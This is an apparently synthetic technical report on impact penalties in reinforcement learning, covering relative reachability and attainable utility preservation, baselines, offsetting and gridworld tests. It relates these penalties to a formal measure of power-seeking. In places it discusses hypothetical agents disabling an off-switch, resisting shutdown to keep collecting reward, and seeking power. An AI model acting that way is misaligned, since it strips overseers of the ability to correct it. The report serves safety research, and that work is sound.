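# How the Same Learned Value Estimates Serve Impact Penalties and Power-Seeking

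## Side effects, value functions and the question of dual use

An impact penalty is a deduction from an artificial agent's reward, meant to discourage the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Two well-known penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, use estimates of how well the agent could pursue many different goals from its current state, and they reduce the reward when an action changes those estimates. Researchers have also used the average of such estimates as a formal measure of power. The quantity that designers compute to keep an agent cautious is therefore very close to the one that a power-seeking agent would try to increase.

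### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for reaching the far side of a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A robot that has learned this task well will walk straight through the vase, because going round takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward. The robot's learning hasn't failed, so more practice would only make it break the vase more reliably. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed a version of this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which the robot has to move a box. They argued that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment in effect makes the agent indifferent to all the others, so it may do great damage for a tiny gain on the task.

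The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the specified reward leaves out. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the vase with the eggs an agent breaks to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but the robot can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer, whereas nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out breaking the eggs as well as the vase.

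Subtracting reward for breaking the vase solves the problem only for that vase. The robot might still short out an electrical socket, damage a wall, or kick a credit card under the fridge, an example from Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) compare this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to describe an action's consequences without an endless list of everything it does and does not affect. They want designers to have to specify only what the agent should do.

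According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), designers usually adjust the reward by hand to correct each bad behaviour. But they discover the behaviour only after it has done damage, such as breaking a vase, and correcting the reward doesn't undo that damage. This may be tolerable for a vase, but it is less so for expensive equipment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant that breaks such equipment because of a badly chosen reward.

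Sometimes a designer could hardly have foreseen what the reward leaves out. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) opens with an example in which Alice rewards a robot for getting to a pot of gold and for preferring dirt paths. She never considers lava, so her reward has no term for it, and the robot drives into lava when deployed. The paper proposes that the robot treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she meant. Impact penalties don't require a theory of what the designer had in mind.

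The problem is no longer limited to toy robots. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares how agents that operate ordinary computers repair damage. Its criteria include "side harms", which cover whether the repair itself caused downtime, disruption, or legal or ethical risks.

Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect a general remedy for side effects. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, side effects are likely to be bad on average, because they disturb surroundings that people have arranged, at least in part, to suit themselves. The second reason describes only a tendency, since the status quo in a burning building isn't worth preserving, but it is enough to make "change less" a sensible default when the designer knows nothing more specific.

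The crudest definition of "change less" penalizes the agent for any distance between the present state of the world and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalized this way would also resist change from every other source, including other agents and the ordinary course of events. The distance also depends on how the designer describes a state. For example, a spinning fan could be described as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time.

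One way to measure an agent's side effects is to compare the result of its action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This requires a no-op, the action of doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues treat as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The state used for comparison is called the baseline. Inaction is an imperfect baseline, since a robot can cause harm by suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box, but it avoids penalizing the agent for things that would have happened anyway. Choosing a baseline does not settle which differences between the two states should count. The penalties in this report count differences in what the agent could still achieve, and they measure these with value functions, a standard tool from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward.

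### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) defines the discounted version as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving to each next state given the current state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. In the room, a state therefore has to record where the robot is and whether the vase is intact. If the designer left the vase out of the state, no calculation over states could show that it had broken.

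A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each state. In this setting, a goal is a reward function, such as "reach the far side" or "put flowers in the vase". A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step is multiplied by γ, one on the third by γ², and so on.

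The optimal value of a state, for a given reward function, is the most discounted reward that an agent could expect to collect from that state if it pursued that reward function perfectly. Work on impact penalties also uses the name "attainable utility" for it. In symbols, for a reward function R and a state s,

$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\,\right],$$

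where π ranges over policies, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards on successive steps, and the expectation is over whatever is random in the environment. The Q-function asks the same thing about a particular action. It is the value of taking action a now, whether or not that is wise, and acting as well as possible for R afterwards:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,V^*_R(s')\,\right],$$

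where s′ is the state that follows.

A small example shows how the two work. The robot moves on a grid, one square per step and never diagonally. The vase is on the square directly in front of it, and the far side is the square just beyond. Reaching the far side takes two steps through the vase or four around it. A charging dock is on the square directly behind the robot. The robot is carrying flowers, which it can put in the vase from any square that shares an edge with the vase's. Each goal gives a reward of 1, once, on the step that achieves it. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values of three first actions are as follows.

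| Goal | Walk into the vase | Step aside | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the far side | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Reach the charging dock | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The top row is the robot's actual task. Walking into the vase brings the reward on the second step, worth 0.9. Stepping aside brings it on the fourth, worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A robot that looks only at this row breaks the vase, and does so for an advantage of 0.17. (It would even rather wait a step and then break the vase than go round.)

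The goals in the other two rows are auxiliary reward functions, which the robot is not instructed to pursue but whose values the designer tracks to calculate the penalty. Compared with doing nothing, stepping aside lowers each value by 0.09, because the robot is one square away and needs an extra step to come back. Walking into the vase lowers the charging dock value by the same 0.09 and the flower value by the full 0.90. No entry in the table assigns a value to the vase itself, but the damage still shows up because the robot can no longer achieve the flower goal.

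In a room this small, anyone can fill in the table by counting steps. In larger environments the agent has to learn the values, commonly by Q-learning, an algorithm that Farahmand traces to Christopher Watkins's work of 1989. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest current estimate for any action in the new state. The agent learns this way from experience, without prior knowledge of how the environment works. But the learned values are only estimates, and a penalty computed from poor estimates will discourage the wrong things.

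### What a collection of values describes

A value function measures how well an agent could do at one goal from a given state. A collection of them, over many goals, comes close to an inventory of what the agent can still do. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues treat the optimal values for a set of goals as the coordinates of a state, so two states are far apart when they differ in what the agent can achieve from them. This handles the fan fairly well, because the positions of the blades make almost no difference to most goals, and the fan can spin without the state moving far. When a key slips down a drain, it moves only a few centimetres, but the state moves much further because every goal behind the locked door becomes harder.

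The set of goals is useful only if it stands in for the goals people care about. The designer cannot simply specify the correct reward function, because she does not know it. The hope is that different goals depend on some of the same things. Turner and colleagues observe that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. Similarly, damaging a versatile machine interferes with every goal that needs something the machine could have made. If goals overlap in this way, an agent that remains able to achieve a broad set of them will probably remain able to achieve the right one, even if the right one is not in the set. This is a claim about how environments are structured, and experiments can test it.

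Researchers originally developed collections of this kind to make agents more capable, not for safety. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Horde, which Sutton and colleagues proposed in 2011 for learning many value functions in parallel from a single stream of experience. It also describes the universal value function approximators of Schaul and colleagues (2015), which take the goal as an input alongside the state, so that one learned function covers a space of goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) uses the same construction, with one reward function for each goal. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it for industrial control, where the goals are target settings for a process.

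The overlap with capability also deserves to be taken seriously because anyone with an accurate Q-function can get a good policy from it by choosing the highest-valued action in each state. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) treats a collection of value functions over diverse goals as the basis for agents with many skills for this reason. The designer can use the flowers row of the table to see how much value would be lost if the vase broke, and a robot could use the same row to arrange flowers.

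### One set of numbers, two uses

An impact penalty uses the collection to measure how much the agent's action changes the values of the other goals, then subtracts an amount based on that change from the ordinary task reward. In relative reachability, there is one goal for each state, which is to be in that state. Attainable utility preservation instead uses a set of reward functions that may be random.

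The other use starts from a definition of power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a person in restraints has little power because most goals have become harder to reach. Optimal value measures the ability to achieve one goal, so its average over many goals measures the ability to achieve a range of them. With some adjustments, this average becomes the paper's formal measure, POWER. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

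An earlier measure, empowerment, had already served both purposes. It uses information theory to measure how much an agent's possible actions can determine its future states. Researchers usually reward agents for increasing empowerment, which leads them to avoid walls and pick up keys. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing it instead, so that a cleaning robot would have a reason not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. They also saw that a simple penalty would fail. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. An agent penalized for empowerment might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

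An impact penalty of this kind computes a good part of the value estimates that a power-seeking agent needs. Whether that matters depends first on the sign with which the estimates enter the agent's reward. In the example, a robot that maximised only its average value on flowers and charging would score 0.41 by walking into the vase, 0.81 by stepping aside and 0.90 by staying put. It would leave the vase alone, as would a penalised robot if the penalty were heavy enough. The two robots behave differently when there is something to gain. If the key to a storeroom is on the floor, the power-seeking robot picks it up, because every goal that needs something from the storeroom becomes easier. A penalty on lost value alone does not discourage a robot from taking the key, but a penalty on both gains and losses gives it a reason to leave the key where it is.

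Gains and losses are measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether an action counts as a gain. Suppose a technician is about to switch off a robot that can disable the switch. Compared with the moment before, disabling the switch changes little, because the robot could already pursue its goals. Compared with doing nothing, which ends in shutdown, it is a large gain. Turner and colleagues give this kind of case as their reason for penalizing gains as well as losses, since the agent must remain able to do what a correction asks and people must remain able to make the correction.

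The values in the table measure how well the robot could achieve each goal, even when the goal is someone else's. People want a ban on side effects to stop the agent from harming their interests, and Amodei and colleagues call side effects a proxy for that harm. The proxy can fail even when nothing is broken. Suppose the robot clears its path by lifting the vase onto a high shelf that the owner can reach only with a ladder. The robot can still put flowers in the vase almost as quickly as before, so its values hardly change.

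## Relative reachability: charging for lost access to states

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Relative reachability turns that loss into a number, and Krakovna and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the task reward at every step, so that the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state the agent's action led to, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state. The deviation measure d measures how much the two states differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts against the task reward. Many earlier safety methods used hard constraints instead, which would forbid making the omelette however large the reward.

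### From reachability to a penalty

The reachability of a state y from a state x, written R(x;y), is the optimal value of x for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching y and nothing otherwise. If a policy π takes N_π(x;y) steps to get from x to y, then

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where γ_r is the discount factor for reachability. With γ_r = 0.9, a state three steps away has reachability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a state that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. (This convention discounts the final step as well, so the numbers are smaller by one factor of γ than those in the earlier table.) If γ_r is 1, distance stops mattering and R(x;y) is simply the highest probability of ever getting to y.

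Nobody has to search through whole policies to compute this. Every state has reachability 1 from itself, and for x ≠ y,

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_{a} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y),$$

where p(z|x,a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z. The agent looks one step ahead, picks the action whose outcomes have the best average reachability of y, and discounts once.

The simplest penalty built from reachability is 1 − R(s_t;s′_t), the unreachability of the baseline, which measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent makes return impossible. Breaking one vase therefore incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred, and an agent that has broken one has no reason under this penalty to spare the other ninety-nine. If a task requires an irreversible action, that action incurs the full penalty, and any later damage adds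 nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that a cook rewarded only for reversibility loses the same amount by breaking an egg as by setting the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability compares access to all the states, including the baseline:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t;x) - R(s_t;x)\big),$$

where M is the number of states. For each state x, the agent pays for any drop in reachability below what it would have been from the baseline. If x has become easier to reach, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero, so the agent gets no refund. The penalty is the average of these amounts.

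Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases, in which the agent's task is to do nothing. There are four states: both vases whole, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. The baseline has both vases whole, so the agent can reach all four states from it. With γ_r = 1, breaking vase 1 gives a penalty of 2/4, because the agent can then reach only the two states in which vase 1 is broken. Breaking vase 2 as well leaves only one reachable state and raises the penalty to 3/4. Plain unreachability would give a penalty of 1 in both cases. With discounting, the penalty for breaking vase 1 is (1 + γ_r)/4, which is slightly less than half because the state with only vase 2 broken was already one step away from the baseline.

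The penalty grows with the damage but quickly levels off. It averages over the 2ⁿ states of this kind in a room with n vases, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Relative reachability therefore improves on plain unreachability, but its penalty is still far from proportional to the harm.

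### The choice of baseline

The starting state works as a baseline only if nothing but the agent ever changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test called Sushi to show what happens otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. After that, the agent can't reach any state with uneaten sushi, so it is penalized if the baseline is the starting state. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They use the term interference for this behaviour, in which the agent prevents changes that are unrelated to its own actions.

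Agents that work on files and databases can have the same fault. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite relative reachability as a precedent for sorting an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a whole file recovered the original contents but erased what another person had written since. Dropping a database table that the agent had created could likewise erase a row that someone else had added. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a comparison with that state would not detect the lost row.

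The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose a vase on the belt will smash when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalized for the difference. Once it has collected the reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it smash. Undoing one's own effects in this way is called offsetting.

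*Conservative Agency* had proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the outcome of the agent's latest action only with what would have happened if it had done nothing instead. The agent is penalized for lifting the vase off the belt in the same step that it earns the reward. On the next step, doing nothing leaves the vase safely off the belt, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

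The trouble with so short a memory is that it misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it smashes, it would have smashed even if the agent had done nothing on that last step, so the agent never pays. The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the current state and another from the baseline, and the vase smashes only in the rollout from the current state. Turner and colleagues compared the two at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later times. For each state x, they replace the reachability of x from s with

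$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, R\big(s^{(k)};x\big),$$

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k steps of doing nothing from s.

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline can fail to give the agent a reason to prevent harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives an example in which an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the agent leaves the door open. The rollout predicts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The designer wants the agent to close the door, even though doing so is also a form of offsetting.

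*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* therefore recommends running the inaction baseline from the start of the episode and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The designer would reward every state in which the vase is whole, so the agent would lose reward if it smashed the vase later. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore side effects while it holds on to that reward. They added that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off, and that some tasks have no finishing point. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

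All the inaction baselines also rely on the assumption that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but then someone has to define a default for each kind of task. Rollouts have a similar weakness. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jumping agent that, in the simulation, takes off but then cannot prepare for landing.

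### The tests in Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and deviation measures in three small grid environments. Two of them, Sushi and Vase, are the conveyor belts described above. In the third, Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the right. Pushing it right is also strictly irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the other side of it. A good penalty therefore has to distinguish this small irreversible change from the larger one of trapping the box in the corner.

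The agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every state and action. They trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The agents estimated reachability from their own experience, starting with every state treated as unreachable from every other. After each move, an agent updated its estimate for every pair of states that the move could help to connect. A perfect simulator supplied the outcome of doing nothing, so the agents didn't have to learn it.

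A hidden performance score measured whether the agent did what the designer wanted, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad one. The researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment, and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. The results show what each penalty can do when its weight is well chosen, but a designer who had such a score for a real task would hardly need the penalty. Lindner and colleagues add that the useful range of weights may be narrow, so lowering the weight in steps could turn an agent that does nothing directly into one that does damage.

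In the table, "discounted" means γ_r = 0.99 and "undiscounted" means γ_r = 1. All the relative reachability rows charge for losses only.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
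| | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| | Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which the researchers tested only with discounting, gave nearly the same results as discounted relative reachability. The one unclear result was in Vase with the inaction baseline, where the agent sometimes avoided offsetting when AUP penalized only losses. The researchers attributed this to learning that had not fully converged.

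Some of the passes are weaker evidence than they seem. Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline because the agent can never return to the starting state there, so the penalty is always 1 and can't influence the agent's choices. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so those two environments mainly test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour. Box is the only one of the three in which the unpenalized agent did the damage, scoring 0. With every baseline, relative reachability brought that score close to 1 and unreachability left it at 0.

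Undiscounted relative reachability escapes offsetting even with the inaction baseline, and the reason is simple. An agent holding a whole vase can still break it, so it has lost access to nothing that the do-nothing world offers. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, and the agent pays for the delay until it breaks the vase. The escape comes at a price, because an undiscounted penalty ignores every change that the agent could reverse, however slow the reversal would be. It also depends on charging for losses only, since the rescue increases what the agent can reach. (Whether a penalty charges for gains also affected whether agents disabled an off-switch in a fourth environment.)

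Krakovna and colleagues designed these environments to expose faults they had already identified, and they describe avoiding those faults as a bare minimum. According to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, the researchers behind AUP separately ran a similar comparison and got similar results, except for one baseline in the off-switch environment. The results are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one implementation, but they do not show how the penalties behave in environments not built around known faults.

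### Value-difference measures

Relative reachability and AUP are both instances of what Krakovna and colleagues call value-difference measures:

$$d_{VD}(s_t;s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big).$$

Each x is a source of value, V_x(s) is the value of state s according to that source, w_x is a weight, and f is a summary function that turns each difference into a penalty. In relative reachability, the sources are the states themselves, V_x(s) is the reachability of x from s, every weight is 1/M, and f(d) = max(d, 0). In AUP, the sources are a set of reward functions and f(d) = |d|, the absolute difference, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. The designer can choose the sources and the summary function independently, and the experiments included relative reachability with the absolute difference and AUP with a penalty only for losses.

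The choice of sources determines what counts as a large effect. If each vase had its own goal, such as "have vase 7 whole", and there were no discounting, each broken vase would add the same amount to the penalty, and the flattening described above would disappear. Krakovna and colleagues instead suggest keeping the states as sources but giving more weight to those that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

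Without information of this kind, a penalty measures how much changed, not whether the change was bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste. The system would choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising β doesn't help, because a heavy enough penalty just makes the system shut the plant down. They note that well-chosen value functions could make the distinction, but then the designer must again specify what matters.

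### Why not measure total control?

Empowerment might look like a simpler way to do the same job. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A).$$

The mutual information I(S;A) is the number of bits of information the actions A provide about the later readings S, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomize its actions. In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight such states has an empowerment of three bits.

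A designer could penalize any fall in empowerment below the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that this penalty can miss the loss of some states when the agent gains others. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place, so that the vase smashes and the sushi survives. The agent can no longer reach states with a whole vase, but it can now reach states with uneaten sushi. If it has gained as many states as it lost, its empowerment hasn't changed and it gets no penalty for the vase. Relative reachability does penalize the loss, because it takes the difference for each state separately and discards the gains before averaging. If it compared average reachability instead, the gains could cancel the losses.

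A count of a person's options can be high even when they can't achieve any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and a robot that decides which of the person's controls work. If the robot blocks all four goals but leaves seven irrelevant switches working, the person has 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. If it freezes the switches and makes every goal achievable, the person has only about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore block the goals and leave the switches working.

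Relative reachability partly shares the same weakness when it weights all states equally. Jamming a switch that nobody uses halves the number of reachable states, just as breaking a vase does, so the agent receives the same penalty for both.

### The number of pairs

To compute the penalty exactly, the agent needs the reachability of every state from every other. Turner and colleagues note that the work of naively estimating this grows with the square of the number of states. A room of 100 squares with ten breakable vases has 100 × 2¹⁰, or 102,400, states, which makes more than ten billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't practical beyond small grids, and they suggest using a set of representative states instead. In a large environment the agent may also never return to exactly the same state, so they propose a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar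 one. That version needs a measure of similarity between states, which brings back the problem of the spinning fan.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tried replacing the table with a small neural network, a universal value function approximator. Its method rewards the agent for staying able to reach randomly chosen future goals, which in deterministic environments gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In the largest test, a puzzle with three coins to collect and three boxes in the way, the exact method ran out of memory. The agent with the network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty. With two boxes, the exact method was still feasible and caused none, compared with 0.53 for the network and two for no penalty. The network's errors therefore allowed side effects that exact values would have prevented.

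Methods for learning such functions have improved since then. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, learn a quasimetric, a distance that can differ by direction. This suits irreversible changes, since a whole vase may be one step from broken while a broken one is infinitely far from whole. Discounted reachability falls exponentially with this distance, so one learned function covers every pair of states. They used it on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and on a real robot that handles objects. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, improve the distances by adding estimates of which movements are physically possible over a short period. Both groups wanted agents that reach goals more reliably, and neither used the distances to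 penalize side effects. Doing so would still require choosing which states to average over and predicting what happens when the agent does nothing.

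## Attainable utility preservation: charging for changed ability at random goals

Relative reachability treats every state as a goal, so it needs a value for every pair of states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Agency*, uses only a short list of goals. In their experiments, they generated the goals at random.

### The penalty and its scaling term

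The designer supplies the task reward R and a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on. For each auxiliary reward, the agent compares the Q-value of its action a with the Q-value of the no-op ∅. It then adds up the absolute differences:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

The agent receives the task reward minus λ times this sum, divided by a scaling term Z(s):

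$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The penalty compares each action with doing nothing on that one step (the stepwise inaction baseline), so doing nothing is never penalized. The weight λ has the same role as β in relative reachability. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as how strongly the designer suspects that R is wrong.

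The penalty needs a scaling term because Q-values have no natural unit. Doubling the auxiliary rewards leaves the best way of pursuing them unchanged, but it doubles the Q-values and therefore the penalty. Dividing by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing cancels the doubling. Adding 1 to the reward in every state also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and it drops out of the differences between Q-values, but it still weakens the penalty because it adds 1/(1 − γ) to every Q-value in the scaling term. Turner and colleagues' alternative, dividing by the penalty for some mild action, removes both effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues later dropped the state-dependent scale and used a plain average over the auxiliary rewards.

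In the robot and vase example, the two auxiliary goals, flowers and charging, have a total value of 1.80 if the robot does nothing. Walking into the vase changes their values by a total of 0.99, and stepping aside changes them by 0.18. Dividing by 1.80 scales these changes to 0.55 and 0.10. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.37 for the first step through the vase and 0.07 for the first step aside. When every step is added up with discounting, the route around the vase is worth 0.49 to the robot and the route through it is worth 0.47.

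So the robot goes around, but only by a narrow margin, because each of its four steps incurs a small penalty for changing its distance from the vase and the dock. A discount factor closer to 1 fixes this by making a step or two of extra distance almost irrelevant. With γ = 0.996, the two routes are worth 0.98 and 0.66. Turner proves a general version of this in his thesis. If the states that result from acting and from doing nothing can each be reached from the other in one step with certainty, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the average change in value is less than 1. A drastic action could in principle change it by nearly 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ = 0.996.

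Scaling also makes the penalty depend on what the agent has left. If each vase has its own auxiliary goal and there is almost no discounting, the penalty is a tenth of λ for breaking one of ten intact vases and half of λ for breaking one of the last two. Under relative reachability, by contrast, each further broken vase tends to add less to the penalty. But as long as auxiliary rewards are positive, the scaled penalty for lost ability can't exceed λ on a single step, however great the damage.

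### Learning thirty-one goals from one walk

An agent with 30 auxiliary rewards has 31 Q-functions to learn, one for each auxiliary reward and one for the penalised reward R_AUP, which it actually acts on. It learns them all from the same experience. Each time it takes an action a in state s and arrives in s′, it makes the same update for every reward function in turn:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\Big),$$

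where α is the learning rate. For the last of the 31, the reward in this formula is R_AUP, which the agent computes from its current auxiliary estimates. Q-learning permits this sharing because the update assumes the best next action for the goal in question, whatever the agent does next. A robot on its way to the far side of the room can therefore learn how to reach the charging dock without ever trying to charge.

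The penalised reward keeps changing as the auxiliary estimates improve, but Turner and colleagues prove that it converges. Because the auxiliary Q-values converge with probability 1, so do the penalty, the penalised reward and the Q-function for that reward. As is usual for Q-learning, the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. It does not show how long convergence takes.

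Relative reachability is a special case of the same method. It uses one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and penalizes only decreases in value. However, an agent that reaches a state and stays there collects the reward at every step, whereas reachability never exceeds 1. Turner and colleagues remove this mismatch by capping the Q-values at 1. Krakovna and colleagues instead add the condition that the agent can't reach the state again later in the same episode.

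Using a short list of goals greatly reduces the number of pairs to evaluate. In the room with ten vases and 102,400 states, 30 goals make about three million state-goal pairs, compared with more than ten billion pairs of states. This reduction is only useful if the 30 goals can represent all the others.

### Why a random goal might protect the real one

Turner and colleagues describe the designer and the agent as playing a repeated game. In each round, the designer specifies a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designer notices a mistake and corrects the reward. The agent does well over the whole game if it can still pursue the correct reward once the designer specifies it.

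They hypothesize that optimal values are correlated even across seemingly unrelated goals, which would let random goals stand in for the correct one. In their everyday example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, although hiking has nothing to do with flying. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the more extreme example of dying, which ends a person's ability to do anything else. He also said that when he wrote the 2019 paper he had no formal account of why the method should work, and that looking for one led him to his research on power.

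Turner points out in the same interview that the comparison with inaction gives the agent a little information about what the designer wants, because it is based on the assumption that an agent that does nothing will still be able to do the right thing later. This assumption fails when the agent must make irreversible choices quickly and the right choice depends on the true goal.

### The gridworld tests

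To give the hypothesis the hardest test they could, Turner and colleagues used meaningless auxiliary rewards. Each reward function assigned every state a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One such function might give 0.93 for standing in the third square with the crate on the left and 0.12 for standing one square over.

They used five small grids, in which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing for up to 20 steps:

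- Options is the Box environment under another name, with a crate that the agent can wedge in a corner on its way to the goal.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent removes the person from the grid by bumping into them.
- Offset, like Vase, tests whether the agent puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it.
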